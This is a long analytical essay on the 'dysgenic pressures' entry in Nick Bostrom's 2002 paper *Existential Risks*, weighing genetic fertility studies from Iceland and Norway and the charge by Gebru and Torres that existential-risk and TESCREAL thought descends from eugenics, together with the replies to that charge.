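# Bostrom's "dysgenic pressures" passage and the eugenics charge against existential-risk studies

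## What Bostrom's 2002 paper says about dysgenic pressures

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) includes a four-paragraph entry headed "'Dysgenic' pressures," which considers whether civilization could stall because less intellectually able people have more children than others. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used the paper to define existential risk and catalogue the forms it might take. The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru cite the entry as evidence that existential-risk thought has eugenic roots, while defenders answer that Bostrom raises the worry only to set it aside.

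Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second part includes disasters that kill nobody, so Bostrom would count it as an existential disaster if people lived on indefinitely but never got much beyond their present condition. The entry on dysgenic pressures depends on this second part.

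Eugenics is the idea that human heredity can and should be improved, and the policies pursued in its name. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Eugenicists used the opposite term, "dysgenic", for trends that they thought would make undesirable traits more common, above all the poor having larger families than the rich. The more recent term "liberal eugenics" covers genetic selection or enhancement that parents choose for their own children without state coercion. The demographer Rebecca Sear (2021), in *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics*, traces this term to a 1998 work by the philosopher Nicholas Agar and thinks it is a mistake. Sear keeps "eugenics" for attempts to improve a whole population, because she thinks a word that covers both a couple's decision about a pregnancy and state-sponsored gas chambers is close to worthless. How far the word fits Bostrom's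 entry depends partly on which usage one adopts, because the entry mentions parental choice but no state programme.

### A crunch, not a whimper

Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes, whose names echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is a relatively sudden disaster that drives intelligent life extinct, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus. In a crunch, human life continues in some form but never develops into posthumanity, Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater mental and physical capacities and much longer lives. A shriek is a posthuman world that achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because one tyrant controls it. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

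Bostrom classes dysgenic pressures as a crunch and lists them in section 5.3, after resource depletion and a world government or other static social order that stops progress. The next entry is "technological arrest", the possibility that the technologies needed for a posthuman world are too hard to build, and the list ends with a catch-all for unforeseen causes. On Bostrom's definition, a crunch is bad because a posthuman future never arrives. Intelligence therefore matters in this entry as a means to that future. The worry is that a population with too few gifted people could not keep an advanced society going, let alone take it further.

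This scenario has little in common with the first of the whimpers, section 7.1, though the two are easily confused because both involve selection working against something people prize. In that section Bostrom discusses the erosion of our potential "or even our core values" by evolution. The whimper comes after the transition to posthumanity and mainly involves machine intelligences and uploads, which are minds copied from brains into computers. Such beings could reproduce almost instantly, so they could evolve very fast. Bostrom fears that the most competitive of them would devote nothing to unproductive "hobbies", and that much of what makes life worth living would count as a hobby in this sense. Intelligence would survive, and the winners might be extremely clever, but they might have no conscious experience at all.

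The distinction matters for the eugenics charge because Bostrom does propose a remedy for the whimper. In an appendix, he suggests that "directed evolution" may be the only way out, in which society would shape selection pressures to favour the hobbyists, for example by taxing everyone else. He adds that this would take coordination by a single agent at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He offers this remedy for competition among posthumans and attaches nothing like it to the dysgenic entry in section 5.3. If it were read as a response to that entry, it would look like a proposal for a global breeding policy.

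### The four paragraphs

Bostrom opens the entry by suggesting that advanced society may depend on having "a sufficiently large fraction of intellectually talented individuals", and that in some places intellectual achievement and fertility currently seem to be negatively correlated. Some critics have since read "in some places" racially. If such selection went on for long enough, he writes, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which he names *homo philoprogenitus*, lover of many offspring. The argument assumes that civilization needs enough talented people, that the talented have fewer children, and that the difference between them and others is heritable enough for selection to act on it. Bostrom hedges the first two claims with "it is possible" and "it seems" and does not state the third. He cites no source for any of the three in this paragraph.

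In the second paragraph, Bostrom notes that IQ scores rose dramatically over the twentieth century, contrary to what one might expect from the first. This is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, puts it at about three IQ points per decade. Bostrom adds that nobody has settled whether the rise reflects real gains in important intellectual functions. The rise answers the first paragraph less fully than it seems to, because schooling, nutrition or familiarity with tests can raise scores while the genetic contribution slowly declines. The Flynn effect therefore shows that any such decline has not lowered scores so far, but not whether there is one.

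In the third paragraph, Bostrom says that genetic engineering is fast approaching the point where parents could choose genes for their children that correlate with intellectual capacity, health, longevity and "other desirable traits". This is what bioethicists call liberal eugenics. It does not fit Sear's narrower definition, because parents make the choice and Bostrom mentions no population target. He forecasts these choices without saying that parents ought to make them, but he offers the prospect as a reason to worry less, so he presumably did not think it sinister.

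The last paragraph is a single sentence, which concludes that "in any case" natural human evolution is far too slow to have any significant effect before other developments make the issue moot. Bostrom does cite two sources here. One is *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a document on using technology to go beyond human limits, of which he was the lead author. The other is a book on nanomedicine by Robert Freitas. Neither is a work of population genetics. They support the claim that technology will soon change the human condition, and his conclusion depends on that claim as much as on the slowness of evolution.

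### How much weight Bostrom puts on it

Bostrom plays the worry down in his verdict on it and by putting "dysgenic" in quotation marks in the heading. At the end of the section on crunches, he also writes that a crunch seems much less probable overall than a bang, and that the possibility should not "play a dominant role in our thinking at this point".

The order of the list, however, is some evidence that Bostrom included dysgenic pressures as a real possibility and not purely as a curiosity to dismiss. Bostrom says that the bangs are listed roughly in order of probability, and a later passage extends this to the rankings in all four classes. On that reading, Bostrom thought dysgenic pressures a more likely cause of a crunch than technological arrest, which is odd for a scenario that the same entry describes as too slow to matter. But the ranking should not be given too much weight, because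 Bostrom offers the order of the bangs as "a basis for further discussion" and disclaims any firm assertion. The catch-all "something unforeseen" is seventh of eleven among the bangs but last in the other three lists, which suggests that Bostrom ordered those with less care. Third place in a short list of improbable things is also compatible with a very low probability.

Bostrom's dismissal is also conditional. He writes that if technological and economic development slowed substantially, "we would have to take a closer look at the crunch scenarios". Section 5.3 dismisses the worry about dysgenic pressures because faster developments overtake it, so a long enough stagnation would bring it back. Bostrom never calls the underlying idea false or objectionable.

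In section 9, Bostrom makes recommendations for dealing with existential risks, none of which concerns who should have children. He calls for more research and public awareness, a framework for international action, readiness for pre-emptive force in extreme cases, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and support for programmes against particular risks such as asteroids and pandemics. He ends with "Maxipok", the rule of thumb that people should maximize the chance of avoiding existential disaster. The closest he comes to discussing dysgenic pressures is his remark that "intelligence augmentation", along with information technology and surveillance, could reduce many risks at once and that there is a strong initial case for pursuing all three vigorously. He does not say whether augmentation includes genetic selection. In a footnote he concedes that such enhancement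 could also make evil people more effective, but concludes that it is still worth promoting. A reader could fairly take this as support for voluntary enhancement, but the paper contains nothing that would extend that support to a policy on other people's fertility.

Bostrom revised the taxonomy in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The abstract refers to "an improved classification scheme" and emphasizes the enormous expected value of even small reductions in existential risk. It doesn't mention intelligence or fertility, though an abstract would hardly list such a minor entry.

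### Is the trend real, and how fast is it?

In 2002 Bostrom could cite only a correlation between achievement and family size. Geneticists have since measured something closer to the trend itself. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) used data from Iceland, where a genealogical database covers nearly the whole population, to test whether people with higher polygenic scores for education had fewer children. The score was a weighted sum over some 620,000 points in the genome at which people differ. The weights came from earlier studies of about 279,000 people outside Iceland and reflected how strongly each variant was associated with years of schooling.

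People with higher scores had slightly fewer children. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an average of 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. Most of this difference came from timing, and the correlation disappeared when Kong and colleagues excluded children whom women had at 21 or younger and men had at 22 or younger. To estimate the rate of change, they halved the effect for women, because a mother passes on half her genome, and divided it by the average of 2.84 children. This gave a fall of about 0.015 standard deviations per generation from the mothers' side. Adding the fathers' side and adjusting for people with high scores having children later gave a total fall of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. The decline they observed directly among people born from 1940 onwards was similar, at 0.012.

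At 0.010 standard deviations per decade, a fall of one standard deviation takes 1 ÷ 0.010 = 100 decades, or a thousand years, about 35 generations. But the score accounts for only 3.74 percent of the variation in Icelanders' education, whereas the full genetic component might account for 30 percent. If the unmeasured part affects fertility in the same way, the rate grows with the square root of the ratio of these percentages, so it becomes 0.010 × √(30 ÷ 3.74) ≈ 0.028 standard deviations per decade. The team made a similar calculation for IQ, using test results from 1,577 Icelanders in which one standard deviation of the score went with 3.8 IQ points. With 15 IQ points as a standard deviation, the four rates give the following times for a fall of one standard deviation.

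| Quantity | Fall per decade | Time to fall one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Polygenic score for schooling | 0.010 SD | about 1,000 years |
| Full genetic component of schooling (extrapolated) | 0.028 SD | about 360 years |
| IQ, from the measured score alone | 0.038 points | about 3,900 years |
| IQ, from the full component (extrapolated) | 0.30 points | about 500 years |

These times assume that Icelandic family patterns will hold for centuries, and there is no reason to expect that. Kong and colleagues stress that the size and direction of the effect could change in a different social environment. They also compare their largest IQ estimate with the Flynn effect, a rise of about 3.0 points per decade, which was ten times as fast and in the opposite direction.

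Bostrom's verdict that dysgenic pressures are too slow to matter holds up fairly well, but it depends on how soon other changes happen. Over one century, even the extrapolated figure amounts to three IQ points, about what the Flynn effect added in ten years. Over five centuries without much technological change, it would amount to a standard deviation, which the Icelandic team would regard as a profound effect. Sear, who has no sympathy for eugenics, similarly argues that deliberate breeding would be very slow because human generations are so long and fertility is so low.

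None of this measures a decline in intelligence. The score is made up of variants associated with staying in school, and people stay in school for many reasons. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia*, a review of genetic studies, reports a genetic correlation above 0.70 between schooling and general cognitive ability, so the two overlap considerably but are not the same. Kong and colleagues suspect that their score also picks up a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification, which would help explain why it predicted family size even among women with the same ten years of education. A variant can also be associated with schooling without causing it, because parents who pass on certain variants also pass on books, money and habits, people tend to have children with partners like themselves, and ancestry can track social conditions. If so, the variant can become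 rarer without changing the trait. This objection doesn't affect the fall in the Icelandic score, which is an observation about gene frequencies, but it weakens the IQ figures in the table.

Norway provides a different kind of test of the dysgenic claim, because its scores have fallen. Average results among male conscripts rose for decades, then declined starting with men born after 1975. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, compared brothers and found both the rise and the fall between full siblings. If the decline came from lower-scoring parents having more children, the mix of families would change from one cohort to the next, but younger brothers would have no reason to score worse than older ones, since both inherit their genes from the same two parents. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but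 genes are not to blame*, call any genetic effect over the period negligible and leave the environmental cause open. The tests themselves may explain part of the decline. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review, lists outdated vocabulary items and reliance on digital tools for arithmetic among the proposed explanations.

The correlation in Bostrom's first paragraph varies a great deal with place and sex, so he could have claimed little more than that it holds "in some places", and that remains true today. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, followed 953,692 Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1981. Higher-scoring men started families later but ended up with more children, mainly because more of the lowest-scoring men were childless. If every child inherited the father's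 score, the pattern would raise average IQ by about 0.17 points per decade. The paper gives this figure only as a summary of the male pattern, since women rarely took the conscription tests and may show the reverse. Swedish men resemble the Norwegians. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education runs in opposite directions for men and women. Data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, point to selection against genetic variants linked to both schooling and cognitive ability.

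Sear and Townsend (2023), in *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, object to the Norwegian paper's use of the term, even though its results count against the dysgenic hypothesis. They argue that using it assumes three things: that higher cognitive ability is desirable, that society would suffer if selection favoured lower ability, and that tests measure a single capacity which genes determine. The third is empirical, and the doubts about polygenic scores bear on it directly. The other two are value judgements. A biologist who found selection favouring people with lower test scores would conclude that they were better adapted to present conditions, and would need a further premise to call this a deterioration.

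That argument seems right about the word, but one can still meaningfully ask, without ranking people by worth, whether a complex society needs a certain supply of some skill. Bostrom asks roughly that question in his entry, and he presents the second belief only as a possibility. He is less cautious about the first belief, since he put "dysgenic" in quotation marks but did not do the same for "desirable" two paragraphs later, where he includes intellectual capacity among the "desirable traits" that parents might select.

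## The claim that existential-risk thought descends from eugenics

Critics who say that existential-risk studies has eugenic roots may mean that its founders took their ideas from eugenicists, that the two bodies of thought share ideas, or that people in the field today look down on the same groups as the eugenicists did. These claims need different evidence. To show descent, a historian would need to trace citations, teachers, institutions or other links, because two groups can arrive at the same worry separately. To show shared ideas, a historian could simply compare what each side wrote, even if the later writers had never read the earlier ones. A claim about present attitudes would need evidence from a fair sample of people in the field, not just a few well-known names.

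### What eugenicists wrote about the end of civilization

In *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), the environmental-studies scholar Tyler Harper sets out the history while reviewing *X-Risk*, a book by the Oxford historian Thomas Moynihan about how people came to realise that humanity could die out. Harper complains that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages, although several of the thinkers Moynihan admires were eugenicists.

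In Harper's account, people before Darwin thought sudden upheavals that nobody could control caused extinctions. Darwin explained extinction as an ordinary result of small changes over long periods, which meant that people could foresee it and plan against it. The eugenics movement offered a plan, and some of its British supporters applied it to the survival of civilization or the species. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world".

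In *Daedalus* (1923), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future that had adopted ectogenesis, the growth of embryos outside the womb. Looking back from that future, he writes that without ectogenesis civilization would have collapsed because of "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". This is invented history, not quite a forecast or a proposal, but it has much the same outline as Bostrom's entry on dysgenic pressures: the wrong people have more children, this endangers civilization, and a new technology arrives in time. Haldane has "little doubt" about the danger, whereas Bostrom hedges it and then says that evolution is too slow to matter. Harper does not make this comparison or mention the entry.

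Ronald Fisher, who helped to unite Darwin's theory with Mendel's genetics, asked in the title of a 1926 essay whether eugenics could solve "the Problem of Decay of Civilizations". He argued that guided evolution might permanently protect society from disaster. In the 1928 Galton Lecture, the physician Charles Bond compared the "biologically feeble" poor to cancer cells and recommended welcoming "the extinction of the degenerate race". The biologist Julian Huxley warned in the 1936 Galton Lecture that humanity would "gradually destroy itself" unless societies widely adopted eugenics.

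These passages are good evidence of ideas shared with Bostrom's paper, but mostly with one small part of it. Fisher, Bond and Huxley feared slow decay through heredity, which Bostrom would class as a crunch if it kept humanity from ever reaching posthumanity. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs such as nuclear war, which do not depend on who has children. The novelist Olaf Stapledon, who also had eugenic sympathies, came closer to describing a bang in a 1931 broadcast, when he warned that an accident or natural catastrophe could wipe out humanity.

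Harper's evidence for descent is weaker. The essay opens with Bostrom's 1999 article on the doomsday argument, which uses probability to estimate when the last human will be born. That argument does not involve heredity, so Bostrom had at least one way into the subject of extinction that did not depend on eugenics. The link between eugenics and transhumanism is better supported, since Bostrom's own *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) discusses *Daedalus* and traces the movement's name to Julian Huxley.

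Harper limits the charge, disclaiming any wish to portray today's researchers as "mustache-twirling villains" and calling their aim of preventing extinction laudable. Harper also thinks Torres was "rather hyperbolic" in writing that Bostrom's philosophy had all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe. But Harper does not think good intentions settle the matter, because many eugenicists had them too. Haldane was a staunch anti-imperialist, and Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. Harper concludes that people who take existential risk seriously should confront this history, especially now that billionaires fund the field. The evidence in the essay is enough to support that conclusion.

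### Gebru and Torres's argument

Gebru and Torres make a much stronger claim in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could do almost any intellectual task. According to a page of the same title from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and "as a result" racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build it. Gebru and Torres are using descent to explain attitudes, so they need evidence of the descent, of the attitudes, and of the causal link between them.

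Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper. The first began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters tried to change who had children by encouraging people with traits they valued to reproduce or preventing people they considered unfit from doing so. The second emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering had raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation with Gebru, Torres says that the main difference between the waves is their method.

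Julian Huxley connects the waves. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, he popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay saying that the human species could "transcend itself", and developed transhumanism while president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The essay predates his presidency, but this hardly matters because he had been promoting eugenics since at least the 1930s and did not stop. The magazine Seen & Unseen quotes him telling a symposium in 1962 that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic". Torres argues that the step from eugenics to transhumanism was short: if selective breeding or technology could produce the best possible humans, why not go on to create something better than humans?

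Gebru and Torres extend the line of descent from transhumanism to six other ideologies. They began using the acronym TESCREAL because so many of the same people were involved in several of these ideologies, especially Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The links below come from Globaia, the Truthdig conversation and Torres's later essay *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*.

| Ideology | Main idea | Link to the others |
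|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to go beyond human limits | Torres calls it the backbone of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Expand intelligence and lifespan without limit, through technology and free markets | First organized transhumanist movement; Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring a break in human history | Its leading figures, Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were both active Extropians |
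| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Its founder, Ben Goertzel, worked at Yudkowsky's institute |
| Rationalism | Train people to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky founded its main website, LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and reasoning to do the most good | Its main organization shared offices with Bostrom's institute |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are a leading moral concern | Torres names Bostrom as a co-founder |

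The argument extends to AGI through Goertzel, who popularized the term and co-wrote the first book on the subject. Gebru says in the Truthdig conversation that Goertzel wanted to create "transhuman AGI", a successor to humanity. She had expected to find eugenic undertones in AI research and was surprised that the link was so direct. The paper also points to the field's interest in IQ, and cites Bostrom's entry on dysgenic pressures when discussing it.

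Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres conclude that the attempt to build a superior being has produced systems with no defined purpose, which nobody can test properly because nobody can list what they are for. They recommend building systems with specific uses instead. They also argue that talk of existential risk helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. Neither the argument about testing nor the one about responsibility depends on the history of eugenics. An engineer could accept both without knowing that history, and someone who accepted the history could still think that a general-purpose system was testable.

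The paper makes a strong case that the people in the table formed a connected intellectual movement, since they clearly knew and influenced one another, but a weaker case that eugenics passed from each to the next. People can adopt some of a predecessor's ideas without the others. A longtermist who wants to prevent pandemics, for example, may have learned from Bostrom about the value of future lives without taking up any view on heredity. In the abstract of a later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics.

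As evidence of attitudes, Gebru and Torres collect offensive remarks by leading figures and favourable citations of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for writing on race and IQ. They also describe a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people's expected value to its long-term aims. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a candidate would lose points for an IQ of 100 and could earn them only for an IQ above 120. The scoring system is stronger evidence than the quotations because an organization designed and tested it. It resembles the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence, but it was meant for judging whom to invest in and had nothing to do with reproduction. These examples cannot show that the movement's ancestry made such attitudes widespread among its members. That would require comparing them with similar people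 outside the movement, such as other academics and technology workers.

The charge had spread before the paper came out, sometimes in a broader form. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), an account of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, reports that some critics trace "all Alignment concerns" to eugenics. *Predatory Data* (2025), by the media scholar Anita Say Chan, connects the data practices of large technology companies to those of the eugenics movement. Torres counts Chan's term "techno-eugenics" among several names for roughly the same phenomenon. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, draws on Gebru and Torres's history and the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the humanity the movement promises to liberate does not include Black people.

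### Is transhumanism a form of eugenics?

Much of this depends on whether transhumanism counts as eugenics. Torres says in the Truthdig conversation that it is "uncontroversially" a form of eugenics, namely liberal eugenics. That goes too far, because Sear reserves the word for attempts to improve a whole population. By that definition, a transhumanist who wants individuals to be free to enhance themselves is not a eugenicist, but one who wants all of humanity to become posthuman may well be. Huxley's 1957 essay fits the definition, because he wanted the species to transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity".

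Transhumanists usually answer that they leave the choice to individuals. An article on the Oxford University Press blog objects that they put autonomy first when denying a link with eugenics, but give it less weight when explaining why a rational person should want to become posthuman. The objection has some force. If reason requires enhancement, refusing it looks like a mistake, and a society that believed this might put considerable pressure on parents without passing any law. But such pressure is still very different from compulsory sterilization, and critics who call both "eugenics" should say which they mean.

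### Origins and truth

Even an unbroken line of influence from Galton to Bostrom would not show that existential-risk research is mistaken. Galton developed the statistics of correlation and Fisher developed much of modern statistics, and both were committed eugenicists. Kong and colleagues measured selection in Iceland with methods that go back to Galton and Fisher, and scholars who reject eugenics routinely use the same methods. Likewise, whether an engineered pandemic could kill everyone depends on biology and public health.

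*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own talk of millenarianism to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid twentieth century. An embarrassing origin is not enough to refute a view, since almost everyone's views have one.

A field's origins can still show where to look for a bad assumption. A field that inherited the belief that intelligence is a single, largely hereditary quantity on which civilization depends might have kept using it without checking it. Sear and Townsend's criticism of the word "dysgenic" concerns assumptions of this sort. The right response is to test the assumption and accept or reject it based on the result, whatever its history.

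### Who belongs in the bundle

The claim of descent fits effective altruism least well. The movement grew partly out of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument, first published in 1972, that people in rich countries ought to give much more to relieve poverty, and it began by trying to find the most effective charities. Torres replies that Singer also endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies. Singer's position is relevant to attitudes towards disability, but it does not show that the case for funding malaria nets descends from transhumanism. Torres's better evidence is that Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote an article with Bostrom before the movement existed. Torres describes the article as a defence of transhumanism, though more exactly it argues that much opposition to enhancing human intelligence comes from a bias towards the status quo.

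The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, argues that the acronym treats opponents as allies. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen says that anyone who delays it will have blood on their hands. Brennan accepts that they share premises, such as the belief that intelligence descended from ours should spread across the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But a shared premise does not make people members of one movement, and many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan does not discuss eugenics, so the essay is an argument against grouping these people together, but not against Huxley's part in the history.

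Torres has answered this in a TESCREAL FAQ and again in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*. In the later essay, Torres denies ever claiming that all members hold the same views and agrees that some effective altruists do not belong. Torres counts someone as a member if they believe we ought to create posthumans, though Gebru may not use the same test. By that test, Yudkowsky belongs with the people who want to speed AI up, because he too hopes for a posthuman future and disagrees with them mainly about when it would be safe to build the AI that could bring it about. This is a fair reply to Brennan, but it makes it true by definition that all members want posthumans, so the interesting question is how many people in AI and existential-risk research qualify. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and a commenter on the essay guessed that 5 to 10 percent of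 adults there are, but neither offers a survey.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh go further than Brennan in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which accuses the critics of imagining a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom, and Sennesh is a neuroscientist. They repeated the accusation in July 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*. Torres calls it "risible" and says that Hughes and Sennesh relied on a few social media posts, because they wrote the article before Gebru or Torres had published anything on the subject. The critics' thesis is about published books, public conferences and known donors, so "conspiracy" is the wrong word for it.

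Hughes and Sennesh are more convincing when they say that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. This counts against the suggestion that the ideas lead naturally to racism or right-wing politics. It is weaker evidence against descent from eugenics, because eugenics also had a progressive wing, which included Haldane and Julian Huxley.

### Existential risk without posthumanity

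Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both extinction and a drastic, permanent loss of potential. He leaves that potential unspecified in the definition, but the four classes of risk are based on the assumption that fulfilling it means becoming posthuman. Other writers have since tried to avoid that assumption. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and leaves open what that potential is. Someone who thinks the best future is one of ordinary people living in peace for a million years can use Ord's definition unchanged, and would have no reason to count a world without posthumans as a disaster.

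Critics doubt that much has changed. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, says that Bostrom's "techno-utopian" definitions and more abstract but very similar versions remain the most popular. Torres reads Ord as believing that humanity must transform itself radically to fulfil its potential, perhaps acquiring superintelligence and new senses such as echolocation. This fairly describes the hopes in the last part of Ord's book, which suggests that keeping humanity as it is forever might waste most of its potential. But the case for preventing extinction in the rest of the book does not depend on those hopes, and a reader can reject them and still think that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be the worst thing that could happen.

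## The passage as evidence: how critics and defenders read it

Critics use the entry on dysgenic pressures to link a founding text of existential-risk studies to the history of eugenics. They usually cite it in a sentence or two and leave out Bostrom's reasons for dismissing the worry. The omission matters a great deal if the charge is that Bostrom feared a decline in human intelligence, but less if the charge is that he adopted some of the eugenicists' assumptions, because he dismisses the worry without rejecting those assumptions.

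### How critics quote the entry

Torres quotes the entry in a January 2023 essay for Truthdig, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Torres, who identified as a longtermist until about 2019, uses it to argue that Bostrom's racist 1996 email was not an isolated lapse. Torres first explains that fear of dysgenic trends once motivated immigration restrictions, bans on interracial marriage and forced sterilizations, about 20,000 of them in California between 1909 and 1979. Torres then quotes the two sentences in which Bostrom mentions fertility and names *homo philoprogenitus*. The quotation stops at the end of the entry's first paragraph and leaves out the other three.

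| Part of the entry | What Torres does with it | Bearing on the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization may depend on a talented fraction | Borrows a phrase but not the claim | Supports it |
| The talented may have fewer children, so humans might evolve to be "less brainy" | Quotes both sentences | Supports it |
| IQ scores have risen | Leaves it out | Weakens the claim that Bostrom feared a decline |
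| Parents may soon choose their children's genes | Leaves it out | Weakens the claim of fear, but supports a charge of liberal eugenics |
| Evolution is too slow to matter | Leaves it out | Weakens the claim of fear |

Omitting parental choice did not help Torres's case, since the same essay later describes transhumanism as liberal eugenics. Torres comes closest to reporting Bostrom's verdict several paragraphs later, when describing the blogger Scott Alexander's claim that dysgenic decline is real but slow as similar to Bostrom's. A reader who knew the 2002 paper might read this as a reference to its last paragraph, but other readers would learn only that Bostrom had listed the decline as a threat to humanity.

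Torres also points out that Bostrom returned to the subject in a 2017 book chapter. He and his colleague Anders Sandberg wrote that IQ "correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies", and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. This is a firmer claim than the 2002 passage's "in some places", and the evidence for it was already decades old. The critics have a fair point that Bostrom was still repeating the correlation fifteen years later. But in the sentence Torres quotes, Bostrom and Sandberg assert only the correlation, not that it endangers civilization.

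Gebru and Torres used the entry again in their 2024 paper on the TESCREAL bundle. According to Globaia's digest, they say that Bostrom lists dysgenic pressures as an existential risk "alongside nuclear war and a superintelligence takeover". All three appear in his paper, but he lists nuclear war second among the bangs and puts dysgenic pressures among the crunches, which he considers much less probable than bangs.

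Journalists have repeated the citation in much the same form. Gault and Pearson (2023), in *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, wrote in Vice that Bostrom had listed dysgenic pressures as an existential threat. In a story carried by the Taipei Times (2023), AFP's reporters wrote that he had "long faced accusations of supporting eugenics" after listing it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *thinking about thinking about existential*, quotes a newspaper account that closely follows Torres, including the six-year gap between the email and the paper. Neither the AFP story nor the passage Drezner quotes mentions that Bostrom thought evolution too slow to matter.

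Torres's criticism in 2021 focused on issues other than the "dysgenic pressures" passage. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, Torres attacks Bostrom's 2002 paper for calling the world wars and the worst plagues "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Torres includes Bostrom's concession that these events were tragic for the people affected. Elsewhere in the essay, though, Torres quotes Bostrom as writing that our first four priorities should be to reduce existential risk, but omits the opening words that limit this advice to utilitarians. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) answers a short book by Torres on the same theme. It responds to objections about utilitarianism, simulated people, transhumanism, surveillance, mass murder and white supremacy, but has no section on eugenics.

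### From one entry to a whole field

Gebru and Torres do not set out their use of the entry as a formal argument, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. "Dysgenic" is a word from the eugenics movement.
2. The worry it names, that less intelligent people are having too many children, was the eugenicists' worry.
3. A founding text of existential-risk studies ranks this worry among the threats to humanity's future, in the same catalogue as nuclear war.
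4. Existential-risk studies therefore inherited eugenic assumptions.

The premise about the word is true, although Bostrom put the word in quotation marks. The premise about the worry is true only of the first paragraph of his entry. In the rest, he sets aside a danger that Fisher and Haldane took seriously. The premise about the catalogue is accurate but misleading about how much weight Bostrom put on the entry.

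Even if all three were entirely true, the conclusion would not follow, because later writers can ignore or reject an assumption in a founding text. The critics also need evidence that people in the field adopted the assumption.

### The defence from completeness

Defenders reply that a catalogue of every existential risk should briefly cover the implausible ones. They add that Bostrom judged this one unimportant, and that describing a hazard does not mean endorsing any policy against it.

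Bostrom's method supports the first of these replies fairly well. He writes that a risk requires only "some subjective probability of an adverse outcome", even if it later turns out that nothing bad could have happened. By this standard he counts the first atomic test as an existential risk, because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. His entry on physics disasters is structured much like the one on dysgenic pressures. He raises the possibility of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, then says that this seems impossible on current theories and that cosmic rays already collide at far higher energies. Including this entry does not imply that he wanted to shut down particle physics.

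But in the section on bangs, Bostrom names several hazards that he left out because they seemed too unlikely, including supernovae, supervolcanoes and a gradual loss of human fertility. He therefore had some threshold for inclusion, and dysgenic pressures met whatever threshold he used for crunches. It may have been low, since he found only four causes of a crunch apart from the catch-all and gives no list of rejected candidates.

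A wish to list every hazard also doesn't explain why the entry is about heredity. A society could run short of skilled people because its schools collapsed or its scientists emigrated, and Bostrom has no separate entry for either. His entry on static societies does mention that many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth, but when he discusses the supply of talent, he considers only who has children. This choice supports the critics' case more than the fact that he listed the hazard does.

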